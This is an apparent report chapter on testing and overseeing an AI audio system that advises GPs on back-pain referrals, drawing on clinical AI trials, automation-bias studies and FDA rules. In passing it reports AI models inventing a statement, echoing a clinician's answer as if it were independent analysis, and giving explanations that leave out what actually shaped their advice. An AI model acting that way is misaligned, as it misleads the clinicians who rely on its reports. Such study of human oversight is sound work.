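At the next stage, the system's output reaches patients and doctors, with someone ready to step in. The study of Google's AMIE at a Boston primary care practice is a good model, although the patients typed instead of speaking. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, while one of seven supervising doctors watched on a shared screen. According to Brodeur and colleagues, the supervisor had to stop the chat if anyone was in immediate danger, if the AI caused the patient serious distress, if the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards the supervisor corrected any errors with the patient. Before the appointment, the treating clinician received the transcript, a summary and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses.

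Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) gives figures from the peer-reviewed version. Of 114 patients who enrolled, 98 completed both the chat and the appointment. The supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats and noted one invented statement. Doctors who had read the transcript found it helpful in 33 of 44 visits. *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) announced the publication, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't establish the improvement the title suggests.

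There were no safety stops in about 100 chats, so by the rule of three the upper limit for the rate of such stops is about 3%. That limit applies only to patients like those in the study. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and participants had to speak English as their primary language, have an account on the practice's website and use a computer instead of a phone. Recruitment was slow, so the researchers doubled the payment to $50.

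AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 90% of patients, and its top three included it for 75%. The researchers took the final diagnosis from the patient's chart eight weeks later. But the doctor could read AMIE's list before the visit, so the list may have influenced the final diagnosis. Evaluators who didn't know which plans were AMIE's rated its diagnoses and treatment plans about as good overall as the doctors', but found the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective.

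DECIDE-AI, a guideline from 2022, covers early studies of this kind. As Fosset and colleagues summarise it, researchers should document how the system fits into the clinic's work, how clinicians interact with it, and how it is changed during the study. Researchers following DECIDE-AI for the back-pain system might disclose, for example, that the developer moved the tablet out of the waiting room because relatives kept answering for patients. Brodeur and colleagues followed TRIPOD-LLM instead of DECIDE-AI.

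### Care quality and patient outcomes in Kenya

AI Consult is among the best-studied language-model tools in everyday care. In Penda's clinics, clinical officers with three years of academic training see patients on their own and type notes. AI Consult uses GPT-4o to read the notes in the background and returns a green mark, a yellow suggestion that the officer may ignore, or a red alert that the officer has to acknowledge. Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer who credits the tool with helping her find an infant's probable heart defect. One case can't show whether patients do better on average, which two large studies tried to measure.

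Korom and colleagues, some of whom work for Penda or OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits to officers who had the tool and officers who did not. Independent doctors who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. The tool would prevent about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

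The second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), was a randomised trial that assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

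The adjusted result instead favours the tool, with an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The raw totals partly reflect differences between clinics, because the clinics contributed very unequally to the two groups. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients seen with the tool but only 9% of the others. The adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, and the data are compatible with anything from 13 fewer to one more.

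Officers who had the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. But doctors in both studies judged quality from written records, and a tool that prompts officers to write more may improve the notes more than the care.

The trial's size also limited the effects it could detect. Its designers planned for the failure rate to fall by half, from 2% to 1%, a reduction few medical interventions achieve. Later simulations suggested that detecting modest differences in hospital admissions or deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. The trial recorded 33 such events, and reviewers attributed none to the tool, but Agweyu and colleagues warn that this doesn't show the two kinds of care are equally safe.

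### Other trials, and the lack of speech

Few studies of language models are randomised trials. *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging* cites a count of 1,048 studies in real clinical settings from January 2022 to September 2025, of which 19 were prospective randomised trials. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) also counted trials that involved patient education or made-up cases, and found 73 up to April 2026. The median trial had 100 participants. Only 14 of the 74 reports on these trials concerned help with clinical decisions.

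Newer trials are moving closer to treatment choices. O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, compared AMIE-assisted care with usual care for patients with complex heart conditions in a randomised trial. Schaekermann and Chen (2026), in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, announced a trial of Google's conversational AI against standard practice with Included Health, a US healthcare provider. Google Research's *SymptomAI* study randomly assigned 13,917 people to one of five AI agents that interviewed them about their symptoms. This design can show which agent interviews best, but not whether people are better off with an agent than without one.

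Hardly any trials have involved speech. In 73 of the 74 reports that Ko and colleagues reviewed, the model received text. In *Conversational AI Phone Calls to Support Patients With Atrial Fibrillation*, Trivedi, Laranjo and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial of automated calls that supported people in managing an irregular heartbeat after they left hospital, but not in choosing a treatment. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* tested AMIE's video version in 300 live consultations, with actors instead of patients. Adams, Acosta and Rajpurkar (2025), in *How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine*, expect voice agents to extend care teams if developers validate them rigorously. Nobody appears to have published a prospective study in which a speech system advised on surgery or the choice of treatment for real patients.

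Two guidelines from 2020 apply to the trials, SPIRIT-AI for the protocol and CONSORT-AI for the report of the results. Under CONSORT-AI, the report should give the version of the AI, describe how people handled its input and output, and analyze its errors. SPIRIT and CONSORT, the general guidelines that these two extend, both appeared in new editions in 2025.

Ko and colleagues found that only 23% of the reports gave full details of the version and 27% included the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a model's answers. CONSORT-AI doesn't ask for the prompt because the guideline was written before chatbots were common, and Ko and colleagues call for an extension for generative AI. None of the 72 reports for which it was relevant fully described how the researchers handled poor or missing input. If a report on the back-pain system left this out, readers would not know what happened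 to patients whose recordings were too noisy to use.

### A trial for the back-pain system

Randomising individual patients allows the smallest trial, but each GP would then see some patients with the system's advice and some without it, and what they learned from the advice could affect how they treated the others. In the study by Korom and colleagues, the share of visits that started with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% as clinical officers learned what triggered the alerts. Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinical officers for this reason. For the back-pain system, randomising whole clinics makes more sense because receptionists and nurses also handle the tablet and its alerts.

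Patients at the same clinic tend to resemble each other, so randomising clinics takes more patients. The number increases by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of patients per clinic and ρ measures how similar patients within a clinic are, from 0 to 1. With 50 patients per clinic and ρ = 0.02, the trial needs about twice as many patients as one that randomises individuals.

Patients in both groups would talk to the tablet, but only doctors in the intervention clinics would see its advice. This separates the effect of the advice from the effect of the interview. Same-day alerts have to go through in both groups, so the trial can't measure whether they help. A third group could use a written questionnaire with simple referral rules, to show whether the audio model adds anything.

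Function after a year, measured for example on a disability scale from 0 to 100, matters most to patients, but a trial with this as its main outcome would need to be large because most patients would get the same advice with or without the system. If the system changed the referral decision for one patient in ten, and those patients ended up 10 points better off, the average would improve by only 1 point. With a standard deviation of 18 points, detecting that difference would take about 5,000 patients per group, or 10,000 if the trial randomised clinics instead of patients.

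It is much easier to measure whether each referral was appropriate. A panel of specialists would judge this from the recording, an independent examination and any scans, without knowing which group the patient was in. Detecting a rise in appropriate referrals from 70% to 80% takes about 580 patients per group, including the allowance for clinics. But, as the Kenyan results show, decisions that reviewers rate as better may not measurably improve health.

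The developer could measure both outcomes by focusing on the patients whose advice would change. Every GP would record a provisional decision before seeing any output, and the researchers would compare one-year function only among patients for whom the system's recommendation differed from that decision. If doctors always followed the system and these patients gained 10 points, the trial would need about 55 of them per group, which would mean enrolling about 550 patients per group. If doctors followed it half the time, the average gain would halve and enrollment would rise to about 2,200 per group. Writing down a decision first may make doctors more careful than usual, so the trial could understate the system's benefit.

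At least one trial of AI in pain care has judged it by patients' function. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* describes a trial by Piette and colleagues in which AI-supported psychological therapy was no worse than standard telephone therapy. More of the patients in the AI group had a meaningful improvement in pain-related disability after six months.

The trial has to count needless operations, meaning spinal surgery within a year that the panel considers not justified by the findings before the operation. It also has to count missed emergencies, such as a spinal infection that doctors diagnosed late even though the patient had described the warning signs. Unnecessary referrals can harm people outside the trial by lengthening the surgeon's waiting list.

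To find patients who wrongly stay with their GP and would otherwise go unnoticed, the trial could take the patients whom neither the GP nor the system would refer and send a random one in ten to a surgeon for assessment. If the surgeon found two who needed an operation, the researchers would estimate that there were about 20 in the whole group. The burden on the patients sent is fairly small, since a referral doesn't commit them to surgery.

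**Stopping rules.** In the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, an independent safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 participants and could recommend stopping the trial. It received reports of serious events within 48 hours. The back-pain trial would need a similar board, with limits that the researchers set in advance. For example, if the limit were missing 1% of patients with danger signs, a system exactly at that limit would miss two or more of the first 20 such patients less than 2% of the time, so two misses should halt recruitment. One miss should prompt an immediate investigation.

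Needless operations may take months to appear, so the board also needs an early warning sign, such as a referral rate far above that of the comparison clinics. The board should be slow to stop the trial for early benefits, because referral results come within weeks and stopping then would leave patients' outcomes after a year unknown.

### Whether trials are too slow

Fosset and colleagues argue that conventional randomised trials are poorly suited to clinical AI. Trials often take years and assume that the treatment stays the same, but developers keep updating AI systems and may have replaced the model by the time a trial ends. Results from one hospital may also not hold at another. The review cites a sepsis warning system used in hundreds of US hospitals. In an independent evaluation, the system identified only 7% of the cases it was meant to detect.

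Their review covers software that predicts risks, not language models. They think language models are even harder to test because the same question can produce different answers. They still regard randomised trials as the best evidence of cause and effect. They propose adaptive trials, which can change while running, and continuous monitoring that triggers a formal study when performance drops.

The Kenyan trial weakens the case against randomisation. It enrolled 9,691 patients in 12 weeks and followed each for 14 days, but the results came out almost a year after enrolment ended. Faster analysis and publication would shorten that delay. Agweyu and colleagues accept that models change quickly, and call their findings a benchmark for one point in time, not a fixed estimate of what such tools can do.

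Much of what a trial tests is how people use the model. In Kenya, officers followed red alerts completely in only 19.5% of the cases that experts reviewed. The experts judged the officers' response unjustified in 71.6%, although the experts had rated 92% of the alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, the models could produce the correct answers, but their users still did poorly. A newer model might generate better questions, but a clinic can't assume that it would solve either problem. Newer models can also be worse at a particular task. Kim and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro responded to slurred speech less often than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

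A platform trial is a practical compromise in which clinics keep recruiting a comparison group while developers add new versions of the system and drop old ones. But each version change divides the patients into smaller groups, and pooling those groups requires assuming that the versions work equally well. Alternatively, the developer could keep one version fixed until the trial ends, and a clinic may well prefer an older model with known results.

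The speed at which models change is a strong argument against repeating a full trial for every update, but a much weaker one against running a trial before the system first influences referrals. A trial can measure effects on referral decisions within months. Measuring patients' function after a year still takes a year, because faster model updates don't speed up recovery from back surgery.

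## Human oversight of the recommendations

The intended-use statement for the back-pain system leaves the decision to the GP, so wrong advice should affect a patient only if the GP accepts it. To prevent that, the GP has to notice that the advice may be wrong, understand what it is based on, have the time and authority to go against it, and then do so.

Suppose the system suggests exercise for a patient with a numb foot because it missed the numbness. A GP who doesn't ask about the foot has no reason to notice the error. A GP who does ask may assume that the system took the numbness into account. Another may know the advice is wrong but follow it anyway because they are running 40 minutes late or because their clinic makes GPs explain every departure from the system. Fear of legal action can lead a GP to accept or reject the advice. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*,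 a review of AI and clinical reasoning, that a doctor may be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one.

### What speech makes harder

A GP can check a typed case by rereading it, but a transcript doesn't show whether the patient's voice affected the advice. If the system suggests exercise partly because a patient sounds old, the transcript is the same as it would be for a younger-sounding patient, and exercise may be reasonable for either. Detecting the bias requires comparing many patients or playing the system the same words in different voices, so a GP can't catch it by reviewing appointments individually.

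The recording contains the voice, but replaying a ten-minute account takes as long as many GP appointments. A GP can skim the 1,500-word transcript in two or three minutes. Playing the recording at double speed would distort the pauses and slowness the GP wants to hear.

The GP could ask the system for its reasons, but the model generates these as text too, and they may leave out what actually influenced the advice. If an old-sounding voice affected the advice, the system could still write "eight months of pain, no numbness, no physiotherapy yet", all of it true, without mentioning age. Sánchez notes that explanations produced after a prediction don't reproduce the model's internal computation, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction.

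### Doctors who received wrong advice

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training that covered evaluating AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, and the adjusted difference was 14 points.

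That average understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the advice was unaltered. If the doctors lost nothing on the three unaltered cases, they lost an average of about 28 points on the three altered ones. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the wrong advice may have been larger. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training reduced the problem.

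Sánchez describes an even larger effect in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. GPs could come to trust a back-pain system in the same way if it happened to make no mistakes in its first month.

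Pathologists resisted wrong advice much better in a trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and pathologists adopted its wrong answer in 12 of those 120, or 10%. Those 12 make up only 0.2% of all readings, mainly because the AI was rarely wrong. A clinic should therefore ask how often pathologists adopt the AI's answer when it is wrong.

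A system that gives no warning can also mislead clinicians. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez cites, of the cancers that an AI system had missed, ten breast-screening readers detected a median of 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they used the system. Similarly, a GP may be less likely to ask about bladder control if the tablet sends no same-day alert.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) is the study closest to the back-pain clinic. In it, 13 family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a voice model. An AI assistant transcribed each conversation and, in 140 of them, showed the doctor likely diagnoses and questions to ask. In the 51 consultations where its leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched that suggestion 29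 times (56.9%).

In the other 120 consultations, the doctors could not see the assistant's suggestions, and they still matched its wrong suggestion in 19 of 47 cases (40.4%). Many of the 29 matches in the first group were probably mistakes the doctors would have made without the assistant, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Without the hidden comparison, all 29 would have seemed to be the assistant's fault. One author is affiliated with the assistant's maker.

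There is little evidence from real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which software could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. This suggests that the doctors didn't simply copy the chatbot's assessments, but it doesn't show how they would have responded to a seriously wrong one.

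### How many errors get through

Suppose the back-pain system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. If GPs catch 60% of the wrong ones, they stop 30, and 20 reach patients.

This assumes that a GP who disagrees with the system will keep to that view. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this with 46 dermatology doctors, who answered questions alone, then saw the answers of CORA, a language-model system that cites its sources, and could revise their own. When doctors were right at first and CORA was wrong, they abandoned their answer in 17 of 48 cases (35%). At that rate, the GPs would drop about 11 of their 30 correct objections, and 31 wrong recommendations would reach patients.

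GPs will also reject some right advice. If they wrongly override 2% of the 950 right recommendations, they add 19 errors, for a total of about 50. The system would have made the same number with no review at all. With W wrong recommendations and R right ones,

errors after review = W(1 − c) + Wct + Ro,

where c is the share of wrong recommendations that GPs at first disagree with, t is the share of those disagreements that they are then talked out of, and o is the share of right recommendations that they wrongly override. With these numbers, review reduces the total only if o stays below about 2%.

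The formula counts all errors equally, although some matter much more than others. A GP who wrongly changes "continue exercise" to a referral uses up a surgeon's appointment, while one who wrongly dismisses a same-day alert may leave a patient with permanent nerve damage. A clinic could therefore let a GP decide alone to refer a patient the system did not suggest referring, but require a second clinician to agree before the GP dismisses an alert.

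The formula also leaves out the errors GPs would make without a system. After seeing CORA's answers, doctors in the study by Chanda and colleagues changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones, so their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

### Ways to arrange the review

A GP could record a decision before seeing the model's advice. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters which comes first, using 70 US doctors and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its diagnoses with the doctor's. Doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored 85%, and those who answered first and then consulted it scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts closest to a referral decision, doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 points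 higher.

Answering before seeing the advice didn't make doctors more accurate. It also doesn't stop them being talked out of a right answer, which happened in the study by Chanda and colleagues even though everyone answered first. But it gives the clinic a record of when the advice changed a GP's mind, which the clinic needs to monitor override rates.

The model must not see the GP's decision. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the model along with the case. In 48% of a sample of these cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the model's supposedly independent list, compared with 3% when the model went first. The doctor's answers sometimes influenced the model even though it was instructed to disregard them. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) raises the same concern, that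 a model can repeat a clinician's own view as if it were independent analysis.

**Quotations and audio clips.** The screen could show the advice beside passages from the patient's account, with a button to play each one. This would solve the replay problem, but supporting evidence can make wrong advice more convincing. Chanda and colleagues asked doctors whether each passage CORA cited supported its answer. When CORA was right and the doctor wrong, doctors switched to its answer 76.9% of the time if they thought a passage supported it and 34% if they didn't. When CORA was wrong and the doctor right, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they did.

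These groups are small, and the researchers didn't control which wrong answers looked well supported. But if the rates held for the back-pain system, about 22 of the 50 wrong recommendations would reach patients if no passage seemed to support any of them, and about 40 would if each seemed to have a supporting passage.

An audio clip can be genuine and relevant without justifying the recommendation. A clip of the patient saying "it runs down my left leg" is evidence of leg pain, but not much evidence that an operation would help. Clips are more useful beside the list of findings, where a clinician can check in a few seconds whether the patient said "no numbness". The system should also offer clips that count against its recommendation. Other kinds of explanation have not been a reliable safeguard either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased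 AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when it came with visual explanations.

Breast screening provides the strongest evidence on using AI alongside more than one reader. Sánchez summarises the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and the reading workload was 44% lower. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI support.

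Checking a referral takes nearly as much thought as making one, whereas a radiologist can quickly check a marked spot on an image. Having a second GP check referrals would therefore roughly double the work. The second GP would help most if they hadn't seen the first GP's decision or the system's advice, but even then the two would tend to miss the same difficult cases.

The system could make one recommendation from the recording and another from the transcript, and require closer review when they differ. The nearest evidence comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained doctors and planted errors in three of six ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three models from different developers.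 They scored 7.6 points higher than the doctors who saw only the recommendations.

Other models may spot planted errors more easily than the mistakes that models tend to share, and one model's recommendations from a recording and from its transcript will share even more mistakes. If the model doesn't understand that a foot "like cotton wool" is numb, both recommendations will be wrong and no review will follow. Disagreement may also be too common to be useful. At the 23.5% flip rate in the earlier invented example, GPs would have to review nearly one patient in four, and some of the disagreements would be appropriate responses to a gasp or a slurred word.

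The screen could show the findings and what counts for and against each option, without recommending one. Sánchez suggests that AI has helped in breast screening and colonoscopy because it points to something the doctor can check instead of giving a conclusion, but nobody has tested that explanation directly. Doctors may still follow a wrong suggestion when they see a list of options. In the study by Cusacovich and colleagues, the assistant showed several possible diagnoses, and doctors' answers still often matched the leading one when it was wrong. A GP who isn't a spine specialist may also get less help from a list than from a single recommendation.

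For a first version of the back-pain system, the clinic could combine the least burdensome arrangements. The GP would record a decision and check the findings with the patient, using audio clips where needed, before seeing the system's advice.

### Loss of skill

Review works only if GPs could make the decision without the system, and routine use may weaken that ability. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced Polish doctors performed without AI in the three months before and after their clinics introduced software that highlights growths. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% after.

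*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the published objections to the study. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas found per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill.

A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no significant loss of skill after a period with AI. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after that period. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3%,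 which was not significantly different from their starting rate after adjusting for differences between patients. The study could have missed a modest loss, because the data for experienced doctors are compatible with anything from 24% lower to 12% higher odds of finding a polyp afterwards.

Neither study involved language models or referrals. In the back-pain clinic, history-taking is probably the skill most at risk. A GP who has read lists of findings for two years may get out of practice at asking about bladder control, and a newly qualified GP may never get that practice. The clinic could turn the tablet off for a random tenth of patients and check whether GPs still ask about danger signs.

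### The patient's part

Only the patient knows what they meant to say, so they can correct errors that the GP cannot detect. At the end of the interview, the tablet could read back the findings that would change the advice, for example "You have no numbness in your foot. Is that right?" It should ask about only a few findings, because a patient in pain may agree to a list of 30 without listening. Some people will also agree out of politeness, so the GP still has to ask about danger signs in person.

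After a correction, the system should process the case again so that it updates the advice as well as the record. It should also keep the original entry and show the GP what changed, because the GP may need to ask another question if a patient reports numbness and then withdraws it. The model also shouldn't accept corrections too readily. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, a doctor pointed out that the model had wrongly described a patient as having a fever, and the model accepted the correction at once. The doctor was right, but a model that accepts corrections so easily might also do so when a patient plays down a real symptom.

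Patients should consent before the recording starts, and should know that software will use it to suggest treatment. The clinic should ask separately for permission to analyse the voice for signs of illness and to keep the recording for testing. Someone who has come about back pain may not expect their voice to be checked for signs of Parkinson's disease. The microphone may also pick up a relative, who should be told about the recording before speaking.

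Patients can consent freely only if those who refuse get an equally good alternative, such as a written form or a longer talk with the GP, without a longer wait. Patients should also be able to stop partway through and ask for the recording to be deleted. Once it is deleted, the GP can no longer use it to check a disputed finding. The clinic could explain this and offer to delete the recording as soon as the patient and GP have agreed on the findings.

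### Whether review makes decisions worse

Some doctors now argue that human review will lower the quality of care once models outperform clinicians. Much of their argument rests on trials that compared doctors alone, doctors with a model, and the model alone. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 US doctors to diagnose difficult written cases using their usual resources, with or without GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 made no significant difference to the doctors' scores, but GPT-4 alone scored far higher than either group.

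The table gives scores in percent. The scores from Goh and colleagues are medians, and the others are averages. The score for CORA alone is calculated from the results on the 192 questions that three doctors rated.

| Study | Doctors without the model | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, written cases | 74 | 76 | 92 |
| Everett and colleagues, the same cases | 75 | 82 or 85 | 87 |
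| Chanda and colleagues, dermatology questions | 71 | 83 | 88 |

Doctors with the model did not outscore the model alone in any of these studies, although the gap in the trial by Everett and colleagues was small enough to be due to chance. BMJ's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points out that such results contradict a basic assumption of medical computing, that a person and a computer together do better than either alone.

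*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 essay in *JAMA* by Ezekiel Emanuel, Vinod Khosla and two co-authors, concludes that AI alone will probably provide better care than AI-aided physicians in tasks such as diagnosis and prescribing. According to *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary by the medical reference service epocrates, the essay cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which human-AI collaboration improved results when people were better than the model and worsened them when the model was better. It also cites 159 simulated consultations in which Google's AMIE prescribed appropriate treatment in 90% of cases, compared with 37% for primary care doctors. Two of the four authors have commercial interests in AI-run care.

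The arithmetic supports part of their argument. If the back-pain system made only 5 errors in 1,000 recommendations, and GPs corrected the same share of them as before, review would reduce errors only if GPs wrongly overrode fewer than about 0.2% of the correct recommendations. Few GPs could keep wrongful overrides that rare, particularly if they saw a wrong recommendation only once in 200 patients.

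Most of the evidence, however, comes from written cases that already contain the relevant facts. In a clinic, the GP also gathers facts, for instance by testing reflexes or checking a foot for weakness, which the tablet can't do. Results also depend on how doctors and the model work together. On the same cases, doctors in the study by Everett and colleagues came within about 5 points of the model, while those in the earlier trial were 16 points behind.

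Treatment decisions are closer to the back-pain case than diagnosis is. In the trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors decided how to manage five written cases. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher but took about two minutes longer per case, a large share of a ten-minute appointment. The same review considers such trials only indirect evidence for surgery. Higher scores on written cases may also not mean healthier patients. Agweyu and colleagues found no significant fall in treatment failures among patients in Kenya.

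No study has shown an audio language model making better referral decisions than GPs, so for now the objection is a reason to measure what review adds to the back-pain system, not to drop it. In every clinic in the proposed trial, GPs record a provisional decision and the system produces advice, so the specialist panel could score the GP alone, the system alone, and the final decision for the same patients. If the system alone did better on some type of decision, such as whether to continue exercise after two weeks of pain, the clinic could begin by limiting overrides of those decisions and keep full review for referrals and danger signs.

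## What regulators require

The amount of outside scrutiny the back-pain system gets before GPs use it depends mainly on whether the law treats it as a medical device. In the United States, AI is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports health professionals' decisions. FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) isn't legally binding, but it explains how the agency interprets that exemption and when developers can expect enforcement.

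Software is exempt only if it meets all four criteria:

1. Its maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a signal or pattern from a system that measures the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
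4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

One of the FDA's examples is almost the same as the back-pain system. It is software that assigns patients with chronic low back pain to a single recommended path, such as conservative management or referral to a spine surgeon, for a health professional to review. A single recommendation normally fails criterion 3 because the FDA regards it as a directive. But it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three criteria.

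The software in the example works from the patient's history, how long the symptoms have lasted, and documented clinical findings. The FDA doesn't mention sound, so a developer can't assume that the example covers a model that takes audio of the patient as input.

### Signal or words

The FDA generally uses "signal" for something that takes special equipment to capture, such as the heart's electrical activity, and "pattern" for repeated measurements of a signal. It treats symptoms as medical information. The question is whether an audio language model is analysing a signal, a pattern or medical information when a patient says "it runs down my left leg".

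There is a good case that it analyses only information, because the microphone is meant to record the conversation rather than measure the patient's body. The patient is answering questions, as they would with a GP, and the FDA describes medical information as the kind that patients and professionals exchange when making a clinical decision.

The opposite argument is that the model receives compressed measurements of the sound instead of a list of words. The FDA treats even five successive heartbeat intervals from a monitor as a pattern, because of how often the monitor samples. It also classes software as a device if it diagnoses bronchitis or a sinus infection from the sound of users coughing or reciting certain sentences. Recited sentences are speech, so the FDA evidently doesn't exempt a sound just because it consists of words.

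In the FDA's cough and recitation example, though, the diagnosis comes entirely from the sound, because everyone recites the same words. The back-pain system gets most of its information from what the patient chooses to say. The guidance has no example between these two, and the answer probably depends on the system's design.

| Design | What the recommending model receives | Does it analyse a signal? |
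|---|---|---|
| Transcribe-then-reason system | Text | Probably not |
| Audio language model that its maker intends to use only the patient's words | Sound | Unsettled |
| Audio language model that reports breathlessness or pain in the voice | Sound | Probably, as with coughs |

A speech recogniser also processes sound, but it outputs the patient's words, not a measurement of the patient's body.

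In the second design, the developer would rely on the word "intended" in criterion 1. The FDA does consider purpose, so software that analyses a retina to unlock a door, for example, is not a device. The developer could state that the system bases its advice on what patients say and not on how they sound, but the model may still respond to the voice, as DeSTA2.5 seemed to do in MedVoiceBias. A developer who makes this claim should therefore support it with flip rates for the same words in different voices.

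The FDA also counts a photograph as a medical image once software analyses it for a medical purpose, even if it was taken for another reason. It doesn't apply this rule to sound, but the same reasoning would cover a recorded interview that software searches for signs of illness.

These rules give developers a reason to leave out the abilities that could make listening worthwhile. A system that detects a gasp or slurred speech is probably a medical device, while one that works from a transcript and misses both may not be. Before choosing a design, a developer can ask the FDA for written feedback through a pre-submission, which comes ahead of a formal application.

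### The other three criteria

**Medical information.** Criterion 2 requires well-understood and accepted sources to support the information's relevance to the patient's care. Symptom duration easily qualifies. Being unable to finish a sentence might too, since doctors already use it to judge asthma severity. Pain inferred from pitch and loudness would be harder to justify because models detected it poorly in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

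The source of the model's medical knowledge also affects whether the FDA treats it as a device. The FDA says that software suggesting a diagnosis from a radiologist's findings remains a device if nobody can verify that the information it draws on comes from accepted sources. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a set of slides from an FDA webinar, attributes this to criterion 2. A general-purpose model that answers from what it learned in training could fail for the same reason. Basing its advice on a named and dated guideline would help it meet the criterion.

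**Recommendations to a professional.** The FDA's leniency towards single recommendations assumes that only one option is clinically appropriate. For many patients with back pain, surgeons disagree about which option that is. Where both options are reasonable, the system could list them in order of preference, which meets criterion 3 without relying on the FDA's leniency. The GP may still simply follow the first option, much as they would a single recommendation.

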